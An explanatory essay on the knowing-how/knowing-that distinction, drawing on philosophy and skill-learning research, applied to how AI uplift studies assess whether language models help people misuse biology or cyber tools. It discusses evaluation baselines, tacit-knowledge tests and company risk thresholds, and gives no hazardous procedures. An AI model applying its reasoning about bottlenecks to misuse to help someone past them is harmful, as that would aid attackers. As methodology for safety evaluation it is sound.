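# Knowing how and knowing that in judging how much AI helps misuse

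## What is the difference between knowing how and knowing that, and why does it matter for AI misuse?

Knowing-that is knowledge of facts that a person can state in sentences, such as that Turin is in Italy or that swimming is a sport. Knowing-how is practical competence at a task, such as swimming, playing the piano or making a pie. Psychologists call roughly the same pair declarative and procedural knowledge. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction a subject of debate in 1949 with *The Concept of Mind*, which argued that the two are different kinds of knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

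The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates the difference with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and tells a learner that this is a way she could swim too. The learner believes this, and it is true, so she now has a correct answer to the question "How could I swim?" But she might still drown in the pool. A good book on strokes and breathing would teach her many more facts, but she would still have to practise in the water.

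Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use in doing a task but have not put, or cannot put, into words. A swimmer's feel for the water is one example. A cook who turns her oven down without thinking, because she has noticed that it runs hot, also has tacit knowledge, though she could explain it in one sentence. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a paper on the risks from language models and biological design tools, defines tacit knowledge to include both knowledge that people seldom document well and knowledge that is hard to put into words. So we can't tell from the label "tacit" alone whether a text could convey the knowledge.

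Governments and AI companies want to know whether language models, which mostly answer in text, could help somebody make a weapon or attack a computer network. If people who try this fail because they lack facts, a model trained on much of the published literature could remove that obstacle, but if they fail because they lack practised skill, it might change very little. Which of these is closer to the truth affects what tests a developer should run and how much weight the results deserve.

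### Uplift and its baseline

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. In a typical trial, one group works with a language model and the web, a second group works with the web alone, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the phrase "human uplift study" a misnomer because it suggests a gain, and some of these studies find no improvement.

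An uplift figure depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose 30% of people finish a task with web search, 40% with last year's model and 45% with this year's. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over web search and 5 over its predecessor. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, distinguish the control condition, which is the comparison group within one study, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparisons between studies or over time. Both have become harder to choose as AI tools spread into ordinary software. If the baseline rises with each new model, each increase can look small while the total grows large, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

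OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, compares a model's help with a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This keeps the baseline from creeping up as tools improve. But a model that gives large uplift by this measure could give very little in a trial that measures what it adds to the tools people already have today.

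### Three claims that people run together

There is a familiar argument for expecting AI to be of little use to would-be attackers. The dangerous facts are already in libraries and on the internet, the argument goes, and what such people lack is skill, which nobody learns by reading. This combines three claims:

- Missing facts are not what holds misuse back.
- Missing skill is what holds misuse back.
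- Text cannot supply the missing skill.

Each of them could be true while another is false, and they call for different evidence.

Even if the claim about facts is correct, skill need not be the obstacle, because people may lack materials, money or any wish to do harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that supplies and equipment are the true bottleneck in biology. It argues that automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck in future, that some kinds of knowledge help people past it, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even while other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but they do not show that a lack of knowledge is what limits misuse now.

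Some people who otherwise worry about AI support the claim about skill. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, wrote that in biology, skill is "often the primary barrier" for an untrained person. They took this as a premise of their small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory and did not set out to test it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also counts specialised expertise and tacit technical knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

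Neither paper treats this as reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift* argues that language models may be lowering the skill barrier, although its evidence comes from tasks done on a computer. Romero-Severson and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can reproduce know-how that people usually acquire through years of practice. The reassuring argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about text. If skill is the main barrier and a model can teach even part of it, the model is more dangerous than one that only repeats facts a person could have looked up.

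The evidence on the claim about text is mixed, partly because "skill" covers so much. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* predicts that AI assistants will largely fail to convey muscle memory, but will help more with undocumented adjustments that somebody could put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer some of experts' unstated knowledge from their decisions and express it as steps for a novice. This finding applies much more to judgement than to manual skill. OpenAI does not assume that AI is unable to help people gain skill. Its *Preparedness Framework* lists "skill-building" and assistance with laboratory work among the things that a dangerous model might speed up.

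Knowing how is awkward to test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that the company made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Some questions were meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and others to be answerable only by people who had tried the work themselves. But a question with a written right answer covers only knowledge that somebody has already put into words, so a high score is no evidence about whether a model has the knowledge that nobody has written down.

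### A two-factor model

A very simple model helps to keep the claims apart. Treat a task as a plan followed by its execution:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out

A plan is sound here if it would work when a competent person carried it out. The second factor is the chance that this particular person succeeds if the plan is sound. In the model, an unsound plan always fails. All the numbers in the table are invented.

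| Case | Sound plan | Carrying it out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Perfect plan, same execution | 1.0 | 0.04 | 4% |
| Same plan, tenfold better execution | 0.5 | 0.40 | 20% |

Out of a thousand people who tried, 20 would succeed without help, 40 with a perfect plan and 200 with the better execution. A study that graded only the plans would record the largest possible improvement, from half of the plans being sound to all of them, even though only 20 more people in a thousand would succeed.

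Doubling either factor doubles the chance of success, so a person who became twice as good at the practical work would also reach 4%. But success can never exceed the smaller factor, and execution has more room to improve. The chance of a sound plan is already 0.5 and can only double, while the chance of executing it is 0.04 and could in principle rise twenty-five times. If the two starting values were swapped, help with planning would be the main concern.

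Each of the three claims concerns one of the model's two factors. The claim that facts are not the obstacle means that the chance of a sound plan is already fairly high. The claim that skill is the obstacle means that the chance of carrying out the plan is low, and the claim about text means that a language model cannot raise it. Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a similar line between "real uplift", a gain in what people can do in an actual laboratory, and knowledge-based uplift. Their participants had to work out a procedure and then perform it, so finishing the task depended on both factors.

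The model leaves out some large effects, including that of retries. If each attempt to carry out a sound plan has an independent 0.04 chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.34. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance that the plan is sound gives about 17%, close to what tenfold better execution achieves in a single try. Independence is a strong assumption, since somebody who lacks a skill may fail in the same way each time. People also learn from failure. In the Los Alamos pilot, some participants who failed on their first attempt succeeded on their second, after brief guidance from an expert.

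That guidance shows that the model also omits the feedback between planning and doing. A person who sees that something has gone wrong revises the plan and tries again. Advice on what went wrong improves both the plan and the next attempt, so its effect can't be assigned to a single factor in the model. Plans also differ in how much room they leave for error. A plan that an expert would grade highly may require more dexterity than a beginner has, and a cruder one might suit the beginner better.

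The formula would need a separate factor for materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one. The formula also leaves out intent, because it applies only to people who try. How many people try, and how long they persist, affects the number of successes as much as either factor does. Trials help little with this because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals with different motives and constraints.

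### Who the user is

How much the help matters also depends on the practical skill of the person asking. Advice that is nearly useless to a beginner can matter a lot to a trained person. Suppose a trained person has the same 0.5 chance of a sound plan as the beginner in the table, but a 0.4 chance of carrying it out. A perfect plan raises the trained person's chance of success from 20% to 40%, and the beginner's from 2% to 4%. Both chances double, but the trained person gains 20 percentage points while the beginner gains 2.

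A novice here means a person with little or no hands-on experience of the task. The Los Alamos participants were novices in this sense, since they were laboratory employees who had never done this kind of bench work. Company policies often use the word, or a similar one, for someone more capable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. An earlier version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic uses to decide what safeguards its Claude models need, referred to people with basic technical backgrounds and gave an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example. A trial that finds little benefit for complete beginners may therefore not test the threshold a company has set. The definitions also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety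 rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*.

Many trained people fall between novice and expert. Someone may have good general laboratory habits but no experience of a particular technique, or may write software well but know little about attacking networks. The help useful to such a person may be narrow, such as supplying one missing step or explaining one repeated failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned a trial because it lacked evidence about attackers below expert level. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 participants took on cybersecurity challenges in the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. For experts, the help may involve something new, and OpenAI's highest tier for biological and chemical risk includes a model that enables an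 expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

An organised team has people to do the practical work and can replace a member who lacks a skill. Its competence lies partly in how its members work together, so no one member could write all of it down. In March 2025 Anthropic added a separate threshold to its policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes (Anthropic, 2026). Such a programme may have little use for the basic instruction a beginner needs, but may benefit greatly from an answer that saves its specialists months of trial and error. But a correct answer for one specialist will not help much if the problem is how the group hands work from one person to the next.

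## Is knowing how only a kind of knowing that?

Intellectualism is the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a fact, such as the fact that a certain way of moving in water is a way to swim. Anti-intellectualists think know-how is something else, usually an ability. Most philosophers were anti-intellectualists for decades, until a 2001 article reopened the question.

The answer seems to matter for teaching. People pass on facts by stating them, so if knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, it seems that a swimmer could pass that knowledge on by stating the fact.

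### Ryle's case against intellectualism

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) attacked the intellectualist idea that people act intelligently only when they first consider some truth or rule and then apply it. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent may memorise and recite them all and still play badly. An intellectualist could answer that the opponent doesn't really know these truths, and that he would play well if he attended to the right maxim at the right moment. But the opponent may not think of the maxim when he needs it, or he may think of it and not see that it fits the position, or how to follow it. Telling him a further truth about how to apply the maxim would not help, because he would have to apply that truth too.

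Ryle generalised this into an argument that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. Philosophers disagree about how best to reconstruct it. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has three premises:

- Anyone who performs an action uses their knowledge of how to perform it.
- Knowing how to perform an action consists in knowing some proposition, meaning something that is true or false. This is the intellectualist's claim.
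- Anyone who uses their knowledge of a proposition must contemplate that proposition.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette, using her knowledge of how to make one. According to the intellectualist, that is knowledge of a proposition, so she has to contemplate the proposition to use it. But contemplating is also an action, so she must know how to do that too, which means knowing and contemplating a further proposition, and so on. She could never start cooking. People do make omelettes, so at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the intellectualist's premise that knowing how is knowing a proposition.

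Critics mostly reject the premise about contemplation. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that a person who turns the knob and pushes as she leaves a room shows she knows that this opens the door, though she does it automatically, without putting any proposition to herself. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, the article that reopened the debate, used Ginet's point and also objected to the premise about action. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but somebody who trips and tumbles does not. The premise therefore holds at most for intentional actions, so the regress arises only if people contemplate propositions intentionally. A driver who brakes at a red light need not have intended to think about the light.

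Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that people might intentionally contemplate propositions without being conscious of it, so introspection can't show that Ginet is right. This is possible, but the regress arises only if it happens every time somebody uses a piece of knowledge, and there seems to be little reason to believe that.

Other philosophers have tried to rebuild the regress argument without relying on contemplation. Brian Weatherson's 2017 version starts from the idea that an unintended act can be intelligent, as when a driver remembers to check her blind spot. Applying the right knowledge at the right moment would then take know-how, whether or not the person intends it, and the regress would start again. Intellectualists can answer that such an act is evidence of know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This answer stops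 the regress but does not explain what the bad chess player lacks.

Ryle's original argument refutes the view that skilled people silently consult a rule before each act. But someone who thinks skilled people know a fact and act on it without consulting it can reject the premise about contemplation and accept the rest of the argument. Some scholars think Ryle meant to refute only the first view.

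Ryle had another argument, adapted from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and adding more statements of the same kind doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to use it. Jason Stanley has since answered that such a pupil doesn't understand the word "if", because understanding it would dispose him to draw the conclusion. But that answer relies on a disputed theory of meaning.

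Ryle also wrote about teaching: "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods." Discipline here meant exercises, together with criticism, examples and some verbal advice. Rules and recipes describe what competent people already do, and he thought they were useful mainly to learners, as "banisters for toddlers". He also distinguished training from drill. An army recruit learns to march by drill, which makes the movements automatic, but he learns to read a map by training, which teaches him to recognise and correct his own mistakes.

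In *The Concept of Mind* Ryle added that a person can know in part how to do something but cannot know a fact in part, and that people learn skills gradually but facts fairly suddenly. Carlotta Pavese, an intellectualist, replied in 2017 that a person can also know in part who came to a party. This is knowledge of facts, and it comes in degrees because the full answer has several parts.

### The argument from grammar

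Stanley and Williamson drew their main argument from the way English speakers talk about knowledge. In the sentence "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", linguists usually treat the words after "knows" as a question. The sentence is true if Mary knows a proposition that answers the question, for example that the kiosk at the station sells Italian newspapers. "Mary knows how to play the piano" appears to have the same structure. If it does, Mary knows how to play when she knows a proposition that answers the question of how to play.

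That question can be about how people in general play or how Mary herself plays, and about how she should play or how she could. When we credit Mary with a skill, we mean that she knows how she herself could do it. She doesn't need to know every way, just as someone with only one recipe for pasta still knows how to make pasta. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the resulting definition, that a person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way of doing it that she knows is a way she herself could do it.

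The definition is too broad, because the learner at the swimming lesson meets it and might still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore also required that the person grasp the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation".

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire and thinks "his trousers are on fire", not realising that the man is himself. When he realises this and thinks "my trousers are on fire", he is thinking about the same man and the same trousers, but now he runs for water. In Stanley and Williamson's view, a cyclist and a well-informed spectator can likewise know the same fact about a way of riding, but only the cyclist thinks of that way practically. They admitted that explaining what it is to think of it practically would take substantial philosophical work.

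The intellectualists' evidence from grammar is weaker in other languages. A French speaker can say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", which contains no question word. Russian has a separate verb for knowing how. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the ordinary verb for knowing, but does not know how to play it, using the separate verb. Intellectualists reply that the first half of the Russian sentence can mean that John knows how people in general play, in which case the sentence is not a counterexample. Noë's more basic objection was that Ryle's distinction concerned the mind, not the sentences people use to describe it.

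Intellectualists also have an argument based on intentional action rather than language. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting the right wire by chance has not defused it intentionally, and a natural explanation is that she did not know which wire to cut. If intentional action always requires knowing the means, anyone who uses know-how intentionally also knows some relevant fact. Intellectualists explain this by saying that the know-how consists at least partly in knowing that fact. Kieran Setiya's counterexample to the premise about intentional action is a person recovering from paralysis who clenches her fist on purpose without believing that she can. Even if know-how always needs some factual knowledge, it may need something else as well.

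### What the skilled person has

Noë's best objection is that Stanley and Williamson assumed their conclusion when they argued for practical modes of presentation. They inferred that these modes must exist because know-how could not otherwise be factual knowledge. With the burning trousers, we have independent grounds for saying that John's two thoughts are about the same fact, but we have no such grounds in the case of the cyclist and the spectator. Noë added that even if Stanley and Williamson were right, the old distinction would survive in their theory as one between two ways of knowing facts.

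Noë also defended the view that know-how is ability. Stanley and Williamson had described a master pianist who loses her arms and still knows how to play, and a ski instructor who knows how to do jumps that she can't perform. In Noë's view, the pianist keeps her ability, at least for a while, but can't use it, just as she couldn't without a piano. The same is true of an instructor who once did the jumps. If she never could do them, she knows how the jumps are done, which is factual knowledge, but she doesn't know how to do them.

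This handles both examples well, but ability alone is not enough for know-how. Katherine Hawley showed this in 2003 with the case of Susie, who tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but Susie taps her cigarette packet whenever she smokes, without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. So she succeeds every time without knowing how to annoy him.

Susie lacks a correct understanding of what she is doing, and John Bengson and Marc Moffett make such understanding central to know-how. Bengson and Moffett (2007) argued that a misunderstanding can undermine a person's know-how even if he has both the ability and the relevant factual knowledge. They later gave the example of a swimmer from the tropics who is very familiar with swimming motions, which are a way to escape an avalanche. He has no idea what snow is, so he does not know how to escape an avalanche. They conclude that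 know-how is acquaintance with a way of acting, together with a correct and complete conception of it. Acquaintance here is the sort of knowledge a person has of a city. It differs from knowing facts about the city, and it also comes in degrees.

Pavese has done the most to explain what a practical mode of presentation might be. Stanley had tried to do without one. In 2011 he suggested that someone learning to swim knows only how she could swim after training, and that to know how to swim she would have to know of a way she could swim in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick replied with the case of Mary, a good swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims but is physically unchanged. Somebody shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her, truly, that she can swim like that now. She then knows the fact that Stanley required, but she would still drown if she tried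 to swim.

In 2015, Pavese proposed modeling the practical way of thinking on a computer program. A program divides a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can carry out, and combines them. Similarly, a person thinks of a task practically when she represents it through instructions she can carry out. "Fold in the egg whites" may be a single instruction for a cook, while a child needs it divided into smaller steps and may be unable to do some of them. This makes the practical way of thinking much less mysterious, because we understand why one machine can run a program and another can't.

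It also ties knowing the fact closely to being able to act on it. Critics such as Neil Levy object that the brain controls skilled movement through representations that don't involve concepts, and others appeal to evidence from amnesia. Pavese has answered Levy's kind of objection by extending her account to include such representations of movement. But the further intellectualists go in this direction, the less the facts they describe resemble facts that a person could write down.

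### Can one person tell another how?

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which people learn something by taking another person's word for it. Poston (2016), in *Know How to Transmit Knowledge?*, argued that testimony passes on facts easily but not know-how, and that intellectualism must therefore be false. If Bill knows how Obama will govern and tells Hannah, she knows it too, provided she understands him and has reason to trust him. But if Bill knows how to ride a bike and tells Hannah how, she still doesn't know how to ride one. In a similar example from Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard, an expert guitarist describes every finger movement in his signature riff to Roger. Roger learns that this is the way to play it, but he can't play it.

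Hawley (2010), in *Testimony and Knowing How*, also questioned whether apparent cases of gaining know-how from testimony depend on the speaker's being trustworthy, as they would if they were really testimony. We learn a great deal from talking to people without simply accepting what they tell us. For example, a tennis coach might suggest a change of grip, and the player might find out that it works by trying it. She has then learned from the coach without having to take the coach's word for anything. Hawley did not claim that testimony can never give people know-how.

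Peet, in *Testimonial Knowledge-How*, answered with the case of Sally, a tourist looking for a composer's house. A passer-by tells her it is the red house on Bond Street. She knows her way to Bond Street, so she now knows how to find the house. In a second version, the passer-by has no idea where the composer lived and tries to mislead her by naming a red house he has noticed, which happens to be the right one. Peet argues that Sally does not know how to find the house here, although the directions would get her there. If he is right, her know-how in the first version did depend on the speaker's reliability, which was Hawley's condition. Some philosophers think know-how can survive this kind of luck and could reject his verdict.

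Poston had anticipated examples in which being told how to do something seems to be enough to learn it, such as an experienced fisherman who learns a new knot, the Bimini Twist, from a description. Poston argued that the fisherman already has the skill of tying knots and learns only how he ought to tie this one. Peet replied with the example of Bill, who has never tied a knot but can tie an overhand knot after hearing two simple steps. Bill does need to be able to handle string and follow instructions, but almost all learning builds on older abilities in this way, and we still count it as learning something new.

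In *Intellectualism and Testimony*, Cath replies that an intellectualist can also deny that Bill the cyclist has the knowledge Hannah needs. Bill knows of a way in which he could ride a bike, but Hannah needs to know of a way in which she could ride one in her normal physical state. If she has never practised, no such way exists, so Bill has no such truth to tell her. By contrast, if Bill tells Hannah to open a keypad door by entering 4359 and pulling up the handle, she then knows how to open it, because she could already press keys and pull handles.

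Cath's explanation does not need practical modes of presentation. Hawley and Stanley have suggested a reply that does use them, in which the cyclist's knowledge is factual but words can't convey the practical way he grasps it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with seeing a murder. A witness can tell a court who did it, but the court does not acquire the knowledge that the witness has from seeing it happen. If this comparison is fair, some ordinary factual knowledge is also hard to pass on. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, a 2019 book chapter, defends the similar view that both facts and know-how are sometimes easy to transmit and sometimes hard.

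According to Peet, the difficulty is that the listener doesn't fully understand the instructions. Instructions for a complex task may have more steps than a beginner can hold in mind. They may also refer to sensations that people know only from attempting the task, such as the feeling of starting to lose balance on a bike. Music students often understand an instruction better after practising what it describes. Peet concludes that if Hannah fully understood Bill, she would know how to ride, even if she were not yet physically able to. Anti-intellectualists will find that a strange use of "know how". But his account also implies that she would normally have to practise, or have done something similar, to understand Bill that well.

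So even if know-how is factual knowledge, one person may not be able to give it to another in sentences. For Cath, the fact Hannah needs to know is not true until she has trained. For Pavese, she must grasp the fact through instructions she can already carry out, so if she can't yet carry out some of them, she has to practise first.

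## How do instructions become skill?

Cognitive science research on memory and practice is relevant to how people learn a skill, whichever side of the philosophical dispute is right. Cognitive scientists call memory for facts and events declarative memory. Procedural memory appears as improved performance, whether or not the person remembers having learned anything. The best evidence that one can work without the other comes from people with amnesia.

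### Learning without remembering

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of a patient known to researchers as H.M., to relieve his severe epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could hardly form any lasting memories of new facts or events. The psychologist Brenda Milner later gave him a mirror-drawing task, in which he had to draw a line between the two outlines of a star while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. People find this hard because their usual movements send the pencil the wrong way. Over three days H.M. became faster and made fewer errors, though each day he had no memory of having seen the task before.

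Milner reported no control group, so her result showed that H.M. could learn but not that he learned normally. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) compared patients who had amnesia or Alzheimer's disease with healthy people. The patients remembered little of the sessions, but they acquired and kept the skill as well as the healthy group did and could apply it to a different pattern. H.M. still had the skill after a year. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues got a similar result with a task in which people try to keep a pointer on a moving target. All 28 of their amnesic patients learned it normally, compared with 66 healthy people.

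In *Preserved learning and retention of pattern-analyzing skill in amnesia*, Cohen and Squire (1980) had amnesic patients practise reading mirror-reversed words, a task that depends much less on the hand. The patients improved at the same rate as the control group and kept the skill for at least three months, but they were much worse at recognising the words they had read. Cohen and Squire took this as evidence that the brain treats knowing-how and knowing-that differently, and many neuroscientists came to think of motor skill as procedural memory.

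### Does skill still need facts?

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, replied that H.M. did use knowledge of facts. Somebody told him what to do each time he began the task, and he used that information before he forgot it. They also described an experiment in which Shumita Roy and Norman Park gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose use nobody could work out by looking. The patients handled the tools better from day to day, but only if the experimenters explained the tools again every day. We would not call somebody a skilled tennis player if she had to be told before every match what a racket was for.

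In Stanley and Krakauer's view, a motor skill requires knowledge of facts to choose the right action and precision to carry it out. They call this precision "motor acuity", meaning smoother and less variable movement. The amnesic patients gained acuity but couldn't accumulate the knowledge. A maze test that Suzanne Corkin gave H.M. in 1965 shows the difference. He traced the maze by touch and became faster with practice, but he made as many errors as before because he never learned the route.

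This account fits the amnesia experiments well, but it doesn't fully explain how H.M. learned mirror drawing. In healthy people, the brain's automatic correction of movements interferes with mirror drawing for at least the first few days. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* found that this interference shrank slowly with practice and varied a great deal between people. Healthy people can overcome it with a deliberate strategy, but H.M. presumably could not remember a strategy from one day to the next.

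Stanley and Krakauer also use "knowledge of facts" broadly. They describe a boxer who can't explain how he fights a left-handed opponent but can swing his fists and say "this is how". They count this as knowledge of a fact. So even if skill always depends on facts, a learner may need to see some of them demonstrated.

### From stated rules to procedures

The best-known description of how a skill develops is the three-stage model that Paul Fitts set out in 1964 and later developed with Michael Posner. In the cognitive stage, the learner works out what to do and often talks herself through it. In the associative stage, she finds and removes errors and gradually stops talking herself through the task. In the autonomous stage, she performs the task with little conscious thought and continues to improve slowly. *The role of simulation in the development of endovascular surgical skills* describes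 trainee surgeons in these terms. They first get to know the wires and catheters. With practice they work more fluently but still visibly think about the next step, and eventually they no longer need to.

The boundaries between the stages are vague. *C-SMB 2.0*, which presents a more detailed model of how people learn sequences of key presses, calls the original scheme a loose interpretation of everyday observations and of data on aimed movements. The scheme also doesn't explain how a learner gets from one stage to the next.

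Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, argued that people beginning to learn a skill acquire only facts about it. For example, an instructor might tell a learner driver to press the clutch, move the lever and release the clutch. The learner already has general procedures for following instructions, and she applies them to these facts one at a time. This is slow, and she has to keep the facts in mind throughout, which is why beginners mutter to themselves.

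With practice, the driver merges several steps into one, which Anderson called composition. She also builds the facts into the procedure, which he called proceduralization, so she no longer has to recall them. She ends up with a rule such as "if I want to change gear, press the clutch and move the lever", and applies it directly. Anderson called the whole process knowledge compilation.

She then learns when each rule applies. Anderson gave the example of English plurals. A child may have a general rule, "add s", and a narrower one that gives "men" as the plural of "man". The narrower rule takes precedence if it is ready in time, but its speed depends on how often the child has used it successfully. So for a while, the child will sometimes get the word right and sometimes get it wrong. This suggests why a learner who can repeat an exception may still fail to act on it.

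Anderson estimated that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice, and that a student programmer is still only modestly competent by then. Much of his evidence came from students learning to prove geometry theorems, so neither the estimate nor the theory transfers directly to laboratory techniques. The theory explains how a person stops needing the instructions, but it doesn't explain how she develops physical skills such as a steadier hand.

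### When instruction helps and when it interferes

Verbal instruction helps most in the cognitive stage, because the learner does not yet know which action to attempt. By the associative stage she knows roughly what to do, and comments on her own errors help her more than general advice. In the autonomous stage, instruction can make her perform worse if it draws her attention to the steps of something she already does well.

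In 2002, Sian Beilock and colleagues tested footballers as they dribbled a ball through a slalom course. Experienced players using their stronger foot did worse when told to focus on their contact with the ball than when distracted by another task. Novices did better when they focused on the foot, and so did experienced players using their weaker one. The effect of the same instruction depended on how well the person had learned the movement.

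Stanley and Krakauer accept that such monitoring can harm performance but deny that experts stop using facts. A tennis player may switch to a drop shot because she sees where her opponent is standing, and a high jumper may take up an entirely new technique. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate “continuous improvement” in elite sport*, agrees that athletes use facts to maintain and improve their skills. If so, an expert can still benefit from being told something new, though she will have to practise it.

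She may also find it harder to change than a beginner would. *Health Information Literacy and Competencies of Information Age Students*, which applies Anderson's theory to searching for health information, points out that compiled habits are rigid. People who have them struggle to pay attention to intermediate results and adopt a better strategy.

### The power law of practice

On many tasks, people speed up quickly at first and then more slowly. The power law of practice expresses this as

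T(N) = a·N^(−b)

where T(N) is the time that the Nth attempt takes, a is the time for the first attempt, and b determines how fast the time falls. Psychologists have known the pattern for a long time. *Unveiling Learning Strategies in the Mirror-Drawing Task* recounts that Snoddy demonstrated it with mirror drawing, decades before Milner tested H.M.

If a is 100 minutes and b is 0.3, the tenth attempt takes 100 × 10^(−0.3), or about 50 minutes, and the hundredth takes about 25. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts halves the time, so each halving takes much more practice than the one before. The first ten attempts take about 11 hours in total, and the next ninety take about 48.

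Researchers disagree about whether individuals follow the power law of practice. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined 15 experiments in 1981 and found that a power curve fitted better than an exponential one in all of them, but they had averaged the participants' results in each experiment. On an exponential curve, each attempt achieves the same share of the remaining possible improvement. If people learn exponentially but at different speeds, their average can look like a power curve, because everybody contributes to the early gains and only the slow learners are still improving later. When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort fitted curves to individuals in 2000, the exponential curve fitted better for most of them.

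*Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the same 17 data sets with curves that allowed for a slow start. An exponential curve fit best in 15 of them, and 13 of the best-fitting curves included a delay before rapid learning began. The power curves also made some implausible predictions. For one participant in a motor task, the power curve predicted that extensive practice would reduce a typical response to about 0.1 seconds, while the exponential curve predicted 1.7 seconds.

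*Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders* (2025) reports that power curves fit its individual participants well. But exponential curves might fit even better, and Evans and colleagues have stronger evidence because they compared the two directly. A power curve therefore summarizes a group reasonably well, but it is a poor way to predict how one person will perform after a hundred attempts.

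Individuals can also improve in jumps. In one difficult task, people counted through the alphabet to check sums such as F + 9 = O, and 71% of the learning curves had a sharp transition. Evans and colleagues attribute such jumps to people finding a more efficient strategy. They also note that plateaus tend to disappear when people can rest and are given the best strategy at the start, so good instructions can reduce the time a learner spends stuck.

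Most of this research measures speed. Evans and colleagues used only the times of correct responses, so their curves show how quickly people succeed, not how often. Accuracy can follow a similar curve. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026) reports that pupils' average accuracy score on a given musical pitch rose from 0.656 on the first practice to 0.704 on the fifth and 0.727 on the thirtieth. About two thirds of the gain came in the first five practices. Part of the later gain may reflect weaker pupils giving up, since fewer pupils practised the same pitch many times.

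### What a coach can shorten

Practice helps much less if the learner can't tell what she did wrong. In Anderson's theory, a rule becomes stronger when it succeeds, so a learner who mistakes a failure for a success may strengthen the wrong rule. Even an obvious failure can be hard to interpret. A flat loaf may come from old yeast, cold dough or too little kneading, and the baker sees the result only hours later. She could bake ten more without finding the cause, while an experienced baker who watched her might find it at once.

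Experiments suggest that feedback can affect where a learning curve starts or where it levels off. In *Reliability of on-line visual feedback influences learning of continuous motor task* (2023), three groups practised with cursors of differing reliability. The fitted starting values were about 1.0 seconds with the most reliable cursor, 1.2 with the middle one and 1.5 with the least reliable, but the exponent, which corresponds to b, did not differ detectably between groups. In *Task-relevant haptic feedback improves asymptotic performance in de novo arm control acquisition* (2026), participants learned an unfamiliar mapping from hand movements to the joints of an arm, and relevant feedback through touch and force improved the level at which their performance settled.

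Learners often need more feedback than the result of an attempt. *Effect of guided dual-sensory information on motor learning outcomes* (2025) studied beginners at basketball shooting, whose movements improved before their accuracy did. A beginner who counted only baskets might have concluded that she wasn't learning and gone back to her old technique. A coach watching her movements could have told her to continue.

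The power law gives a rough estimate of the benefit of such help. If a coach's advice lets the learner in the example skip her first four attempts, she saves more than five hours, which could decide whether she gives up. But after a hundred attempts of her own, she is only as fast as an uncoached learner after 104, so the advice now saves her less than 20 seconds per attempt. If the coach instead teaches her a method that cuts the time of every attempt by a fifth, the benefit lasts, and her hundredth attempt takes 20 minutes rather than 25. Trials of remote coaching test how much of this help an adviser can give without being in the room.

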